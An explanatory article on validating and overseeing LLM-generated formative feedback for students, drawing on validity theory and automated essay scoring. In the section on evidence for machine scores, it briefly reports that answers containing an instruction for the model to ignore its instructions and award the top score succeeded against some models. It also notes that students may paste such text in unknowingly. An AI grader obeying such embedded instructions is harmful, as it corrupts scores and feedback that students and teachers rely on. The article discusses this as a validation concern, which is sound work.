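# Human oversight and validation before language models give students formative feedback

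## Formative feedback, summative scores and the ways a model's comment reaches a student

Formative feedback is information about a student's work that the student gets while there is still time to learn from it. Examples include a teacher's note that helps a student do the next homework sheet better and a classmate's question about a confusing paragraph. Large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate new text, can now write such comments on essays, proofs, computer programs and short exam answers.

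Teachers have rarely had time to give every student formative feedback. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, report that teaching assistants in university mathematics usually comment on homework by hand and often return it after one or two weeks, if the department can pay for the work at all. *Challenges and opportunities for classroom-based formative assessment and AI* (2023) describes the same shortage in schools, including classrooms in Dar es Salaam where one teacher had as many as 180 students. Writing comments with a language model takes little time, but a teacher still needs time to read them, and the courses that would gain most from automatic comments tend to have the least time to spare. This is why there is a dispute over which checks a comment needs before a student sees it.

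### One answer, a mark and a comment

Summative assessment evaluates what a student has achieved, and the result counts toward a grade, a certificate or a placement. Formative assessment gathers evidence of what a student understands in order to improve ongoing learning. Bennett (2011), in *Formative assessment*, traces the two terms to Michael Scriven, who used them in 1967 for evaluating educational programmes, and to Benjamin Bloom, who applied them to students two years later.

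Suppose students taking a statistics test are told that nine households on a street each earn 30,000 euros a year and the tenth earns a million. They have to say whether the mean or the median income is higher, and why. One student writes, "The mean, because most of the households earn a lot." The mean is indeed higher, at 127,000 euros compared with a median (the middle of the ordered list) of 30,000, but the student's reason is wrong because a single very large income produces the whole difference.

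An examiner who can give one mark for the choice and one for the reason awards the answer one out of two. A tutor reading the same ten-word answer might write, "The mean is indeed higher. Now count the households that earn more than 30,000, and look at your reason again." Unlike the mark, which records how far the answer met a standard, the comment gives the student something to do.

A mark also leaves out most of what the tutor needs. *I understand why I got this grade* (2024) presents a collection of engineering students' answers, each with a written comment and a label determined by the instructor's mark: correct for full marks, incorrect for zero, and partially correct for anything between. Under that scheme, the household answer would get the same label as one that named the wrong measure but explained well what an extreme value does to a sum, even though the two students need different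 help.

An assessment is formative because of how it is used. *Developing the theory of formative assessment* (Black and Wiliam, 2009) defines classroom practice as formative to the extent that teachers, learners or their peers elicit evidence of achievement, interpret it and use it to decide on next steps, and that these decisions are likely to be better, or better founded, than decisions made without the evidence. The definition requires only that better decisions be likely, since even a well-designed step may fail with a particular student. A comment that nobody acts on is not formative in this sense, however good it is. Some legal texts have their own definition.

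The same questions can serve both formative and summative purposes. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, gave statistics students in Munich a mock exam that had been the real exam a year before. Bennett, too, distinguishes the two types of assessment by their primary purpose, with each serving the other's purpose secondarily. He argues that people can tolerate more uncertainty in a judgement when a mistake does little harm and they can reverse the decision, as he thinks they can in formative settings. But a teacher who misjudges the cause of an error still wastes effort, for instance by reteaching a concept to a student who merely slipped. With a model, one fault in its instructions can repeat the same mistake in comments to a whole course.

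### Why a true comment may not help

Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, distinguishes two things a comment can contain: verification, which judges whether an answer is right or wrong, and elaboration, which gives the learner cues toward a better answer. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, offer a more detailed scheme in which feedback should answer three questions for the student, "Where am I going?", "How am I going?" and "Where to next?", and can do so at different levels.

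A task-level comment concerns the work itself: "Your choice is right, but your reason does not fit the numbers." A process-level comment concerns the way of working, as in "Change the largest income and see which of the two measures moves." A self-regulation comment concerns the student's own planning and checking, as in "How could you have tested the word 'most' against the list before you handed this in?" Hattie and Timperley add a self level for remarks about the person, such as "You are a great student", and consider it the least effective because it usually has little to do with the task. They rate process and self-regulation comments highly for deeper learning. Task comments are the base on which these build, and are most useful when the student can use them to improve a strategy.

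An accurate comment can still fail to help a student. In Hattie and Timperley's example, a pupil asked to create mood in a story receives comments on spelling, presentation and length. Very detailed corrections can also keep a student focused on small points instead of the strategy the task requires. When a student lacks the necessary knowledge altogether, Hattie and Timperley recommend more teaching, because feedback works best when it addresses a faulty interpretation the student already has.

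Bennett's distinction between causes of error also applies here. The household answer might come from a careless reading of the question (a slip), a settled belief that a high mean implies many high values (a misconception), or never having learned what a median is (a gap). A slip needs a brief pointer, a gap needs reteaching, and a misconception needs much more work. The comment "You did not mention extreme values" is true in all three cases but tells the student little. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports that model-written comments tend to list the points an answer covered or left out without identifying the misunderstanding behind it. A reviewer who checks only for false statements would let such comments through.

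### From question to comment

Systems differ in their details, but most follow a similar path.

A student on the course knows things the question doesn't state, such as which theorems are available, what notation the lecturer prefers and how much detail a proof needs. Gohr and colleagues, whose system runs on a homework platform at Imperial College London, added such context to each question for the model. As a side effect, the model received a different text from the one on the screen, and instructors could see the difference only by opening the question's configuration. Without the right context, the model may mark as wrong what the course teaches. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) records comments that reported errors in code that students had written just as the course materials did.

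The student's answer comes next, as typed text or as an image that a model transcribes. Anything lost at this stage looks as if the student left it out. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) removed figures from coursework before processing it, so they had to instruct the model not to penalise students for missing figures. The Imperial prototype checks whether a submission breaks off partway, because a comment on half a proof is useless.

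Most systems then add a rubric or a reference solution, so that the model need not solve the problem itself. StudyLabs, the platform in the Munich course, sends the lecturers' correct answers and scoring guidelines along with the task. The Imperial prototype starts from a general mark scheme and has a model rewrite it for the particular question. For the deployed version, the developers had a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering) prepare solutions in advance, and did not edit them. Preparing solutions in advance saves money and improves the comments, but a mistake in a stored solution could affect the comments to every student who attempts the question, and a valid approach missing from the solution may look like an error.

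The prompt, the written instructions given to the model, fixes choices that a teacher would otherwise make case by case. The Imperial prompt tells the model to be concise and specific, and not to be harsh on good solutions with superficial errors or too generous to poor ones. It also tells the model not to give a revised solution or a grade. StudyLabs used a prompt with a different emphasis, including an instruction to "consistently use positive, motivating language". That may encourage a nervous first-year student, but it may also produce praise for a weak answer. Shute advises using praise sparingly, if at all, because it draws students' attention away from the task and toward themselves. She is also cautious about overall grades, because students may look at the grade and ignore the comment. In the Imperial design, a separate step can turn a comment into a mark from 0 to 5, but the developers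 used it only to evaluate the system.

From these materials the model generates the draft. Instructions in a prompt make a good draft more likely without guaranteeing one, and the faults can take many forms. For the household answer they might look like this:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | "You overlooked the household that earns a million." |
| Conflict with the student's work | "You wrote that the median is higher." |
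| Conflict within the comment | "Your reason is sound," and two lines later, "your reason is mistaken." |
| Conflict with known facts | "The mean is always higher than the median." |
| Answer given away | "The mean is higher because one huge income raises the sum." |
| Undeserved praise | "Excellent reasoning!" |
| Discouraging tone | "You should have mastered this by now." |
| Nothing to act on | "Think more carefully about your explanation." |
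| Too much text | Five paragraphs on skewed distributions and income inequality |

The three kinds of conflict follow Qian and colleagues' classification of hallucinations, the usual term for content that a model makes up or contradicts. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an earlier checklist for comments on school mathematics, which covers several of the other rows. Under that checklist, a comment should contain no incorrect statement, withhold the answer, make a good suggestion, point out the error and stay positive in tone.

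Wrong diagnoses can be hard to spot because the surrounding text may be sensible. *FEANEL* (2025), a benchmark built on errors in pupils' English writing, gives an example from GPT-4o, now an old model. The correction changed "is" to "are", and the model correctly explained that the subject and verb didn't agree, but it labelled the error as verb choice. A pupil who went by the label would revise the wrong topic. A model can also miss a problem, as in the programming study, where some comments reported no problems in code that was failing its tests.

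Whether giving the answer away is a fault depends on the student. Shute warns against hints that always end in the correct answer, because students can abuse them, but she also recommends explicit correction for novices and struggling students. *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI* (Prompiengchai, Narreddy and Joordens, 2025) includes a sample prompt that forbids finished code and requests two strategies for improving a program, with a reason for each. There is some tension with the previous steps, because a draft may reveal the full solution that helps keep it accurate. Length is easier to control. Qian and colleagues set a limit of 300 words, and Shute recommends brevity because many learners ignore feedback that is too long or complicated.

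Feedback that interrupts a student while solving a problem can hinder learning, according to Shute, whereas a student stuck on a difficult new task may need it immediately. In the programming study, students saw a notice that a model had written the comment, and they could rate it good or poor. StudyLabs showed its comments only when students asked for them, usually after the last exam question.

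### Four arrangements for delivery

Until a student sees it, the comment is only draft feedback. What happens next varies mainly in who checks it, and when.

One option is review before release, in which a teacher reads every draft comment and approves, edits or rejects it. Prompiengchai and colleagues compare the model to a car's navigation system: the learner drives, and the teacher plans the route and decides when to accept or override a suggestion. A teacher who knows the class can catch problems that the model's input doesn't reveal, such as a comment that relies on a lesson the class never had. But reviewing every comment takes a lot of time. In Munich, the work of 70 students on 38 exercises produced 2,389 comments, so at one minute each, a single mock exam would take a reviewer almost 40 hours. Students would also wait longer for feedback, with little added protection if the reviewer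 approves drafts out of habit.

Alternatively, the teacher sets the rules beforehand and checks a sample of the comments. The rules cover which questions the system may handle, what the rubric contains and what the prompt forbids. Gohr and colleagues wrote their system's instructions in ordinary English so that teachers could change them without programming. If a fault affects a share *p* of all comments and the teacher reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault in one comment out of fifty, reading 50 comments gives a chance of about 64%, and reading 150 gives about 95%, provided the teacher recognises the fault on sight. Sampling suits recurring problems, which the teacher can fix at the source. Students who have already received faulty comments benefit only if someone sends them a correction.

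Software can do the screening instead. In Qian and colleagues' proposed design, one model writes one or more drafts and a second model, the judge, rates them on 16 points. Six points concern the content, seven the direction and level of the feedback, and three the kinds of hallucination. The judge approves a draft for delivery or sends it back for another attempt. Qian and colleagues tested the parts of this design offline, without students. Simpler screens, like the moderation step in the Imperial deployment, look only for harmful content, so they would pass a polite comment that contains a false theorem. Screening by software adds little to a teacher's workload, but the judge is also a language model and can make mistakes.

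Finally, the student may receive the comment at once, with no check on the individual draft. The Munich students got their comments this way. One of the researchers, who also grades the course's real exam, read all of them afterwards. This is a form of human oversight, but it comes too late to stop a bad comment from reaching a student. Buttons for rating a comment have the same limit. Gohr and colleagues mention that a student who catches a tutor's error may learn to think critically, though they still consider most false statements undesirable. Only students who can catch the error would benefit, and a student who needs help with a question will often struggle to do so.

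## Arguments from validity theory: what must be shown for a comment and for a score

Specialists in educational measurement have argued for about a century over what to check for in a test score. Their current method is to write down every claim people rely on when they use a score, then look for evidence for each one. The method also works for checking a language model's comments, but the claims are different and some are harder to test.

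### Validity as an argument

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by three American professional associations, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) holds that this consensus definition makes interpretation and use one idea. Validity is therefore not a property of the test itself, although people often speak as if it were. A reading test can be valid for finding pupils who need extra lessons but invalid for judging their teachers.

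*An Argument-Based Framework for Validating Formative Assessment in the Classroom* (Gu, 2021) describes how to apply the idea, following Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The test developer first lays out the chain of inferences that leads from a student's performance to a conclusion or decision, along with the assumptions behind each inference. The developer then weighs the evidence for and against each inference. The claims and their evidence together make up the validity argument.

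Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, list three inferences that Kane considers the minimum for a standardised test. For the student in the household example, who got one mark out of two, the scoring inference is that the mark scheme suits the question and the examiner applied it without bias. The generalisation inference is that the student would earn a similar mark on another set of questions about averages. The extrapolation inference is that the mark also indicates what the student could do outside the exam, for instance how well they could judge a newspaper report on average pay. Later inferences depend on earlier ones. Burstein and LaFlair argue that if a scoring program is biased against one group of students, the argument fails even if the evidence for the other inferences is good.

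An argument that claims more needs more evidence. *Perspectives on the Validity of Classroom Assessments* (Kane and Wools, 2019) points out that an interpretation close to what the student did rests on few assumptions, while a broad one needs strong support. The same applies to comments. "Your reason does not fit the numbers" adds little to what a reader can see on the page, whereas "You believe that a high mean requires many high values" infers what the student thinks from ten words of writing. A developer can reduce the evidence needed by having the model claim less.

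Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, rejects the joint definition and regards the meaning of a score and the justification for using it as incompatible concerns that call for different methods. The two are hard to separate completely for comments, because an instruction to count households means little apart from what the student should do with it. The distinction is still useful for planning checks, since a teacher can judge whether a diagnosis is true before anyone knows whether hearing it helps the student.

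### Two chains side by side

The chain for a score ends in a decision about the student, and the chain for a comment ends in learning.

| Score | What must hold | Comment | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response → score | The marker applied a suitable mark scheme correctly and without bias. | Response → diagnosis | The comment identifies what went wrong and why. |
| Score → conclusion about ability | The student would do about as well on similar questions and outside the test. | Diagnosis → advice | The advice suits that cause and that student. |
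| Conclusion → decision | This level of ability justifies the grade or placement. | Advice → student's action | The student reads the comment, understands it and acts on it. |
| | | Action → learning | The student understands more than without the comment. |

An examiner can give the household answer the right mark without knowing why the student wrote it, but a useful comment usually depends on the reason. "Count the households that earn more than 30,000" suits a student who thinks that a high mean needs many high values. It distracts a student who misread the question, and a student who never learned what a median is can count the households and understand no more than before. A student who follows the advice but only corrects the sentence may give the same wrong reason for the next list of incomes.

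Losses compound along the chain. If each of the four links holds for 90% of the comments that passed the earlier links, about 66% of all comments (0.9⁴) end in learning. A study that checked only the diagnosis and the advice would find 81% of the same comments satisfactory.

Another advantage of scores is that a test adds up many answers, so some of the errors in marking single answers cancel out, while a comment is often based on one answer. Bennett advises teachers to treat any explanation of a student's error as a hypothesis, which they can test by asking the student to explain, setting further tasks or looking at other work. A model given only one response can do none of this before it writes, though its comment can include a question such as "How did you decide that most of the households earn a lot?"

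### The evidence behind a machine's score

The most detailed list of the evidence a machine's score needs comes from ETS, the American testing organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) compares the evidence needed for human ratings, for older, feature-based scoring engines and for generative AI. Constructed responses are answers that students write or speak themselves instead of choosing from a list. A feature-based engine measures chosen characteristics of a response, such as grammar and organisation, and combines them to predict the rating a person would give. The comparison also has a column for engines that use general linguistic features or a language model's internal representation of the text, which fall between feature-based engines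 and generative AI in transparency. The other three columns, in shortened form, are as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Human ratings | Feature-based engine | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | Question and rubric match the skill; raters train, qualify and agree with one another | Features match the rubric; scores agree with human ratings at launch and afterwards | Reasons for the choice of model, prompt and any fine-tuning; agreement with human ratings; studies of how scores vary over time |
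| Relations to other measures | Moderate correlations with other test sections and other tests | The same, compared with results for human ratings | As for a feature-based engine |
| Response processes | Raters think aloud while using the rubric | Experts annotate scored responses at every score level and review unusual ones | The same, plus expert evaluation of the model's written reasoning |
| Test content | Experts check that question and rubric cover the skill and nothing irrelevant | Experts check the features and their weights | No features or weights to check; experts annotate scored responses |
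| Consequences | Effects on teaching, admissions, morale and anxiety | The same, with human and machine scores compared | As for a feature-based engine |
| Fairness | Reviews of questions; agreement between raters for each group of test takers | Human and machine scores compared by group; tests of whether features work differently across groups | Group comparisons on a sample, analysis of which words influence scores, and reports on the model's fairness and training data |

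Generative AI needs more evidence than a feature-based scoring engine, partly because people can see less of how it works. Experts can inspect the engine's features and their weights, whereas a large language model has billions of parameters that nobody can match to a rubric. The engine also learns to predict human ratings, so evidence for those ratings partly supports its scores. A large language model's scores have no explicit connection to human ratings unless someone trains the model further on rated responses.

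A language model can also give the same response a different score from one run to the next, whereas a feature-based engine always gives the same score for the same feature values. When Casabianca and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, a fine-tuned Llama model scored with perfect consistency but GPT-4 did not. Providers may also withdraw a model version that a testing programme depends on. The recommended remedy is to rescore the same responses at intervals, set a limit on acceptable variation, check that the variation does not harm any group of test takers more than others, and tell score users about it.

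Test takers can also cheat in new ways, such as by writing in their answer that the model should ignore its instructions and award the top score. Casabianca and colleagues tried this on several models, and it worked on some.

They also had GPT-4, now an old model, score more than a thousand responses from three exams. On all three, its scores agreed less closely with human ratings than those of e-rater, ETS's own feature-based engine. On two exams scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4's median score was one point above the human rating for responses that people had rated 1, 2 or 3. A model with the same tendency might write feedback that hides faults from the students who have the most to fix.

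### Which evidence carries over to comments

The record of the model, its version, the prompt and the reasons for choosing them carries over unchanged. A department can keep this record with little effort, and without it nobody can tell whether last year's validation study still applies to this year's tool. In a feedback system, the record should also include the stored solutions and course notes sent to the model with each question.

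Expert annotation matters more for feedback than for scoring. When a model scores an essay, experts can read its written reasoning as supporting evidence for the score. In a feedback system, the written explanation is the product, so comparing it with an expert's annotation of the same response tests the product directly. ETS samples responses from every score level, but for comments it would make more sense to sample by type of error, so that reviewers see slips, misconceptions and gaps, as well as correct answers with unusual methods.

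Comments must also be consistent, but in a different way from scores. Islam's *AI for marking* states that two students who hand in the same answer should get the same mark. They may well deserve different comments, for instance because one has made the error before, and differences in wording do no harm. But if the model attributes the household answer to careless reading in one run and to a misconception in the next, with no new information, at least one diagnosis lacks support. A useful test would therefore have experts classify the diagnosis in each comment and measure how often it changes between runs.

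Checks on unusual responses apply to comments as well as scores. Students submit blank pages, copied questions and answers in the wrong language. An instruction that can make a model give a high score might also make it give praise. Students have less to gain from tricking a tutor than an examiner, but they may unknowingly paste in text that contains such an instruction.

Correlations with other test sections can't validate a comment, because it has no number to correlate. The usual measures of human-machine agreement don't work either, because two teachers can write different comments that are equally good. Bennett suggests substitutes that fit formative assessment. Different observers should draw similar conclusions about a student's skills from the same evidence and make similar adjustments to the teaching. Their conclusions should also match the results of a more thorough method, such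 as a carefully built test of the particular skill.

Fairness matters as much for comments as for scores. To check it, a developer can compare how often the diagnosis is right for each group of students and how much usable advice each group gets, rather than comparing average scores. Teachers can misdiagnose errors too. In Bennett's example, a pupil who is still learning English makes an error in a mathematics problem because of the wording, and the teacher takes it for a mathematical misunderstanding.

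The evidence for human ratings is relevant wherever a teacher reviews draft feedback. Testing programmes train their raters, test them before they start, and can mix in responses with agreed scores to see whether they stay accurate. A department could similarly add drafts with known faults to a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Without such a check, a high approval rate might mean either that the drafts are good or that the reviewer has stopped reading them.

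The ETS list includes consequences, such as changes in teaching, for every method of scoring. But it does not cover whether advice suits the diagnosis or whether students act on the advice. The theory of formative assessment is more helpful for those links.

### Learning as part of the claim

Bennett argues that formative assessment needs two arguments. The validity argument supports the conclusions about students and the adjustments that follow from them. The efficacy argument supports the claim that learning improves as a result, through the mechanism the designers intended. Evidence for efficacy should show that teachers used the method as designed, that the expected intermediate steps happened (for example, that students acted on the feedback), and that students learned more than others did under an alternative practice. Both arguments are needed because a correct diagnosis may not improve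 learning, and learning may improve because of extra practice unrelated to the diagnosis.

The comparison with an alternative is essential because feedback doesn't always help. Bennett cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi in which feedback improved performance on average, but 38% of the effects were negative, meaning that the comparison group did better. The studies covered workplaces as well as education and long predate language models, so the figure doesn't measure the harm rate of any current system. But it is a reason not to assume that an unhelpful comment can do no worse than waste time. There is also less evidence for formative assessment as a whole than its reputation suggests. Gu reports a later meta-analysis in which only 13 of more than 300 studies gave enough information to calculate an effect.

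*A General Framework for the Validation of Embedded Formative Assessment* (Hopster-den Otter, Wools and colleagues, 2019) divides the validity argument into one part for interpreting a score and another for using it, and treats both as critical. Gu lists the inferences in the part on use as decision, judgement, action and consequence. The worked example is an online arithmetic test that gives feedback to primary school teachers and pupils. The framework fits a feedback system with fixed questions, like the mock exam in Munich, better than one that responds to whatever a student writes.

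Gu's framework concerns the quick, often unplanned judgements that teachers make in class. In one example, a teacher watches groups of students struggle with an English text, decides that they lack vocabulary, and has them memorise 50 words a week. According to Gu, the teacher has picked the wrong cause, so learning the words will not solve the reading problem, however diligent the students are. The teacher's observation was accurate and the task was clear, but the explanation connecting them was wrong. A reviewer who looked at the observation and the task separately might have approved both.

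Kane and Wools disagree with Gu about how much weight learning should have. Kane and Wools put the functional perspective first, judging a classroom assessment mainly by how well it serves teaching and learning and valuing accurate measurement mainly as a means to that end. Gu considers the quality of the evidence and its interpretation equally important, and thinks it impractical to expect every formative event to produce learning. The dispute affects what the developer of a feedback tool should study first. For Kane and Wools, a tool with mediocre diagnoses could still pass if students who use it learn more, whereas Gu would count faulty diagnoses as a failing even then. A department can also check the diagnoses in the first week, while effects on learning take months to appear.

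*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer written for simulation training, applies the scoring inference to written narratives as well as scores, and requires a narrative to capture the key aspects of a performance. This requirement addresses how well a comment describes the student's work, but the comment's value as advice depends on what the student does next.

Bennett puts a practical limit on these demands, since not every teacher who uses a method has to collect the data. Researchers can test the method on a reasonably representative group of users, and others can then rely on the results. With language models, they can do so only for a short time. A study of one model version and prompt in a statistics course gives limited support for another version, and even less for a tool that comments on history essays.

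### The case for lighter checks

The usual reason for demanding less of formative comments is that the stakes are low, which is also Bennett's reason for tolerating more uncertainty. An article in Times Higher Education recommends AI for low-stakes formative feedback but warns against autonomous marking where grades affect a student's future. It also argues for open trials, since staff who lack permission may use the tools in secret.

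Low stakes justify a higher tolerance for error, but they don't remove the need to show that the comments help. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, make this point about practice tests, which may be of no benefit unless they are designed to identify misconceptions and give valuable feedback. An institution can use the grade from a flawed exam, rightly or wrongly, but a formative comment serves no purpose if it doesn't help the student.

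Supporters of lighter checks can also argue that mistakes are easy to correct. This is often true in a classroom, where a teacher who sees that a hint has puzzled a student can use that new evidence to try something else and correct the mistake by the next lesson. If a system sends one comment and never receives the student's next attempt, nobody may discover the mistake, and the students in Gu's example could go on memorising words for a term. The argument therefore supports lighter checks for systems that let students revise and respond, provided a teacher sees some of the results. It is much weaker for a comment that arrives after the last exercise of a course.

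The harm from delay is a stronger reason, because comments on homework often come late already. Where students would otherwise get no comments, the fair comparison is between a model's imperfect comment and no comment.

A simple calculation shows when review before release is worth the wait. Let *p* be the share of drafts that would mislead a student, *h* the harm from each, and *b* the benefit of a sound comment that arrives at once. Reviewers catch and withhold a share *c* of the misleading drafts, but the delay reduces the benefit of sound comments to a fraction *d*. Leaving aside the teacher's time, review does more good than immediate release if

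*p* × *c* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *b*.

Suppose one in ten of the model's draft comments is misleading and reviewers catch half of those. If waiting for review takes away a fifth of a sound comment's benefit, review is worthwhile only when a misleading comment does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If waiting takes away only 2% of the benefit, the harm need only be more than 0.36 times the good. Review therefore makes more sense for comments on an essay due in three weeks than for help to a programmer stuck on an error message.

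Delay is an argument against reading every draft before release. It doesn't apply to a validation study before the course begins or to sampling afterwards, because neither delays the comments.

### The case for stricter or different checks

People who receive a score usually have other information about the student, such as earlier marks or a teacher's report, so they can investigate a result that looks odd. A comment goes to the student, who often can't spot its mistakes. Students' ratings may reveal rude or self-contradictory comments, but they can't replace an expert's check of the diagnosis in each comment.

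Formal scoring also has safeguards that comments lack. Testing programmes have a second person rate some of the responses, and universities have appeals procedures, but a student who gets a poor comment on ungraded homework will rarely have anywhere to complain about its content. Even the formal safeguards are under strain. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes a complaint by an MBA student who believed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles complaints from university students, found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than a detection tool's result.

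One can reply that teachers' comments have never had a second rater either, and it would be unreasonable to hold a model to a standard that no teacher meets. But a model can repeat the same mistake in every school that uses the product, whereas mistakes vary between teachers. That is a reason to test the system thoroughly before launch, even if nobody reads each comment.

Comments are also numerous, and schools seldom keep them, so patterns are hard to see. One misleading hint looks like an accident, and only a collection of comments would reveal that the tool always misreads a certain kind of proof. Unlike a teacher speaking at a student's desk, software can store every comment along with the answer and the model version. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep records, with due care for students' privacy, rather than to reject automatic feedback as such.

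Even when small harms add up, preventing them may take more effort than it saves. Suppose 5% of the comments in Munich had misled students and wasted ten minutes each. The 70 students would have lost about 20 hours in total, while a teacher would have needed about 40 hours to review every comment at a minute each. On these invented figures, reviewing everything would not be worth the time unless the comments did other damage, for example to students' confidence.

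The total does not show which students are harmed, however. *The Responsible Development of Automated Student Feedback with Generative AI* warns of a "tyranny of the majority", in which automated feedback overlooks the needs of minorities. If five students who write in a second language lost most of the 20 hours, or several hours each, the average quality of the comments would still look good. A random sample might include few of the comments those students received. Checking for this requires deliberately sampling comments given to small groups, which takes far less work than reading every comment.

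Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at a business school in London, objects on different grounds in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*. An instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each handles 85,000 words for one assignment, and a model can save much of that effort. But if the model drafts the feedback and the instructor barely engages with the work, Copeland argues, students lose access to the expertise they came to university for. Students who distrust AI or find its comments impersonal may also think less of the institution.

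Review before release may also save little time, judging by Copeland's figures. An instructor still has to read an essay to judge whether a comment fits it. That leaves 75,000 of the 85,000 words to read, plus 10,000 words of drafts to read instead of write, which saves some time because reading is faster than writing. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, reached a similar conclusion about marks in a working paper. Wonkhe reports that Ofqual sees "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response.

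The point about expertise is only partly a matter of validity, because evidence that a model's diagnoses are correct would not restore contact between student and instructor. When a model replaces comments that an instructor would have written, students lose that contact, and a validation study should examine this loss as one of the consequences. The loss does not arise in courses where students would otherwise get no comments.

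Instructors' own skill in giving feedback could also stagnate, according to a warning reported in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk 'losing craft of feedback' if outsourced to AI*. If that happened, review before release would become less reliable over time, since it depends on people who can tell a good comment from one that merely reads well. A department could guard against this by having instructors write some comments before they see the model's drafts. It could also compare the drafts with those comments.

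## Records from automated exam scoring

According to *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026), a guide for American state education agencies, software has scored essays in live exams for at least two decades. Because these scores count, testing programmes check them at every stage, from building the scoring engine to handling complaints. Most checks compare the machine's score with a trained person's.

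### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest comparison is exact agreement, the share of answers that get the same score from both raters. It has two weaknesses. A one-point disagreement counts as heavily as a six-point one, and the figure looks good whenever most students get the same score, since even two people guessing would often match. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for both:

QWK = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²

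Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the first rater gave *i* points and the second *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if each rater had assigned the same set of scores to the answers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value.

Suppose two raters mark ten answers to the household question, which is worth up to two points:

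| | Second rater: 0 | Second rater: 1 | Second rater: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: 0** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **First rater: 1** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **First rater: 2** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two raters agree on seven answers, differ by one point on two and by two points on one, so the observed sum of squared differences is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Each rater gave three zeros, four ones and three twos. By chance, each of the two combinations of 0 and 2 would occur 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 times, and each of the four combinations of neighbouring scores 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 times. The expected sum is 2 × 0.9 × 4 + 4 × 1.2 × 1 = 12, so QWK is 1 − 6/12 = 0.50.

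If the second rater had given the most disputed answer one point instead of none, exact agreement would still be 70%, but QWK would rise to 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73. With only ten answers, changing one score by a single point can determine whether an engine looks acceptable, so real evaluations need far more answers.

QWK also has limits that a larger sample doesn't remove. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that it depends on how the scores are distributed and that its fixed penalty may not match what matters for teaching. QWK penalizes confusing a 0 with a 1 as much as confusing a 1 with a 2, even if only one of those differences separates students who understand the median from those who don't.

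### Thresholds and what they miss

In 2012 three researchers at ETS, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines that still shape the field. They ask for five kinds of evidence: that the engine suits the purpose of the test, that its scores agree with human ones, that they relate sensibly to independent measures, that they hold up across tasks and test forms, and that the consequences are acceptable for test takers as a whole and for subgroups. Three numerical thresholds from the framework have become common practice:

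| Comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Machine with human scores | QWK of at least 0.70 |
| Loss relative to two human raters | QWK less than 0.10 below human-human QWK |
| Average machine score with average human score | Difference of less than 0.15 standard deviations |

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that a correlation of 0.70 means the scoring engine accounts for roughly half the variance in the scores (0.70² = 0.49). *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still cites 0.70 as the usual standard for live scoring and 0.80 as a sign of strong agreement.

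The third threshold detects an engine that is too generous or too harsh overall, but it can miss unfairness between groups if applied only to the whole population. An engine that scores half the students 0.2 standard deviations too high and the other half 0.2 too low has an average difference of zero, so the framework also calls for analysis by subgroup. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, report notable gaps between machine and human averages for certain demographic groups on the GRE.

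Later work has questioned how much meeting the agreement thresholds proves. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each human score as a true score plus random error. Averaging two raters' scores cancels part of the error, so an engine can agree with the average better than the raters agree with each other. Suppose real differences between essays account for 70% of the variance in one rater's scores. Two such raters will have a QWK of about 0.70 with each other, and real differences will account for 82% of the variance in their average. Against that average, a perfect engine would have a QWK of √0.82, or about 0.91, and an engine as error-prone as one human would have a QWK of √(0.70 × 0.82), or about 0.76. An engine with a QWK of 0.70 would therefore meet both agreement thresholds despite being more error-prone than a single rater.

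The gap between human agreement and what a perfect engine could score widens when human raters disagree more. On a collection of essays by English learners, Uto found an average human-human QWK of only 0.50. A standard engine reached 0.54, but a perfect one could have reached 0.82. Matching human agreement is therefore a weak standard for any task on which people agree poorly.

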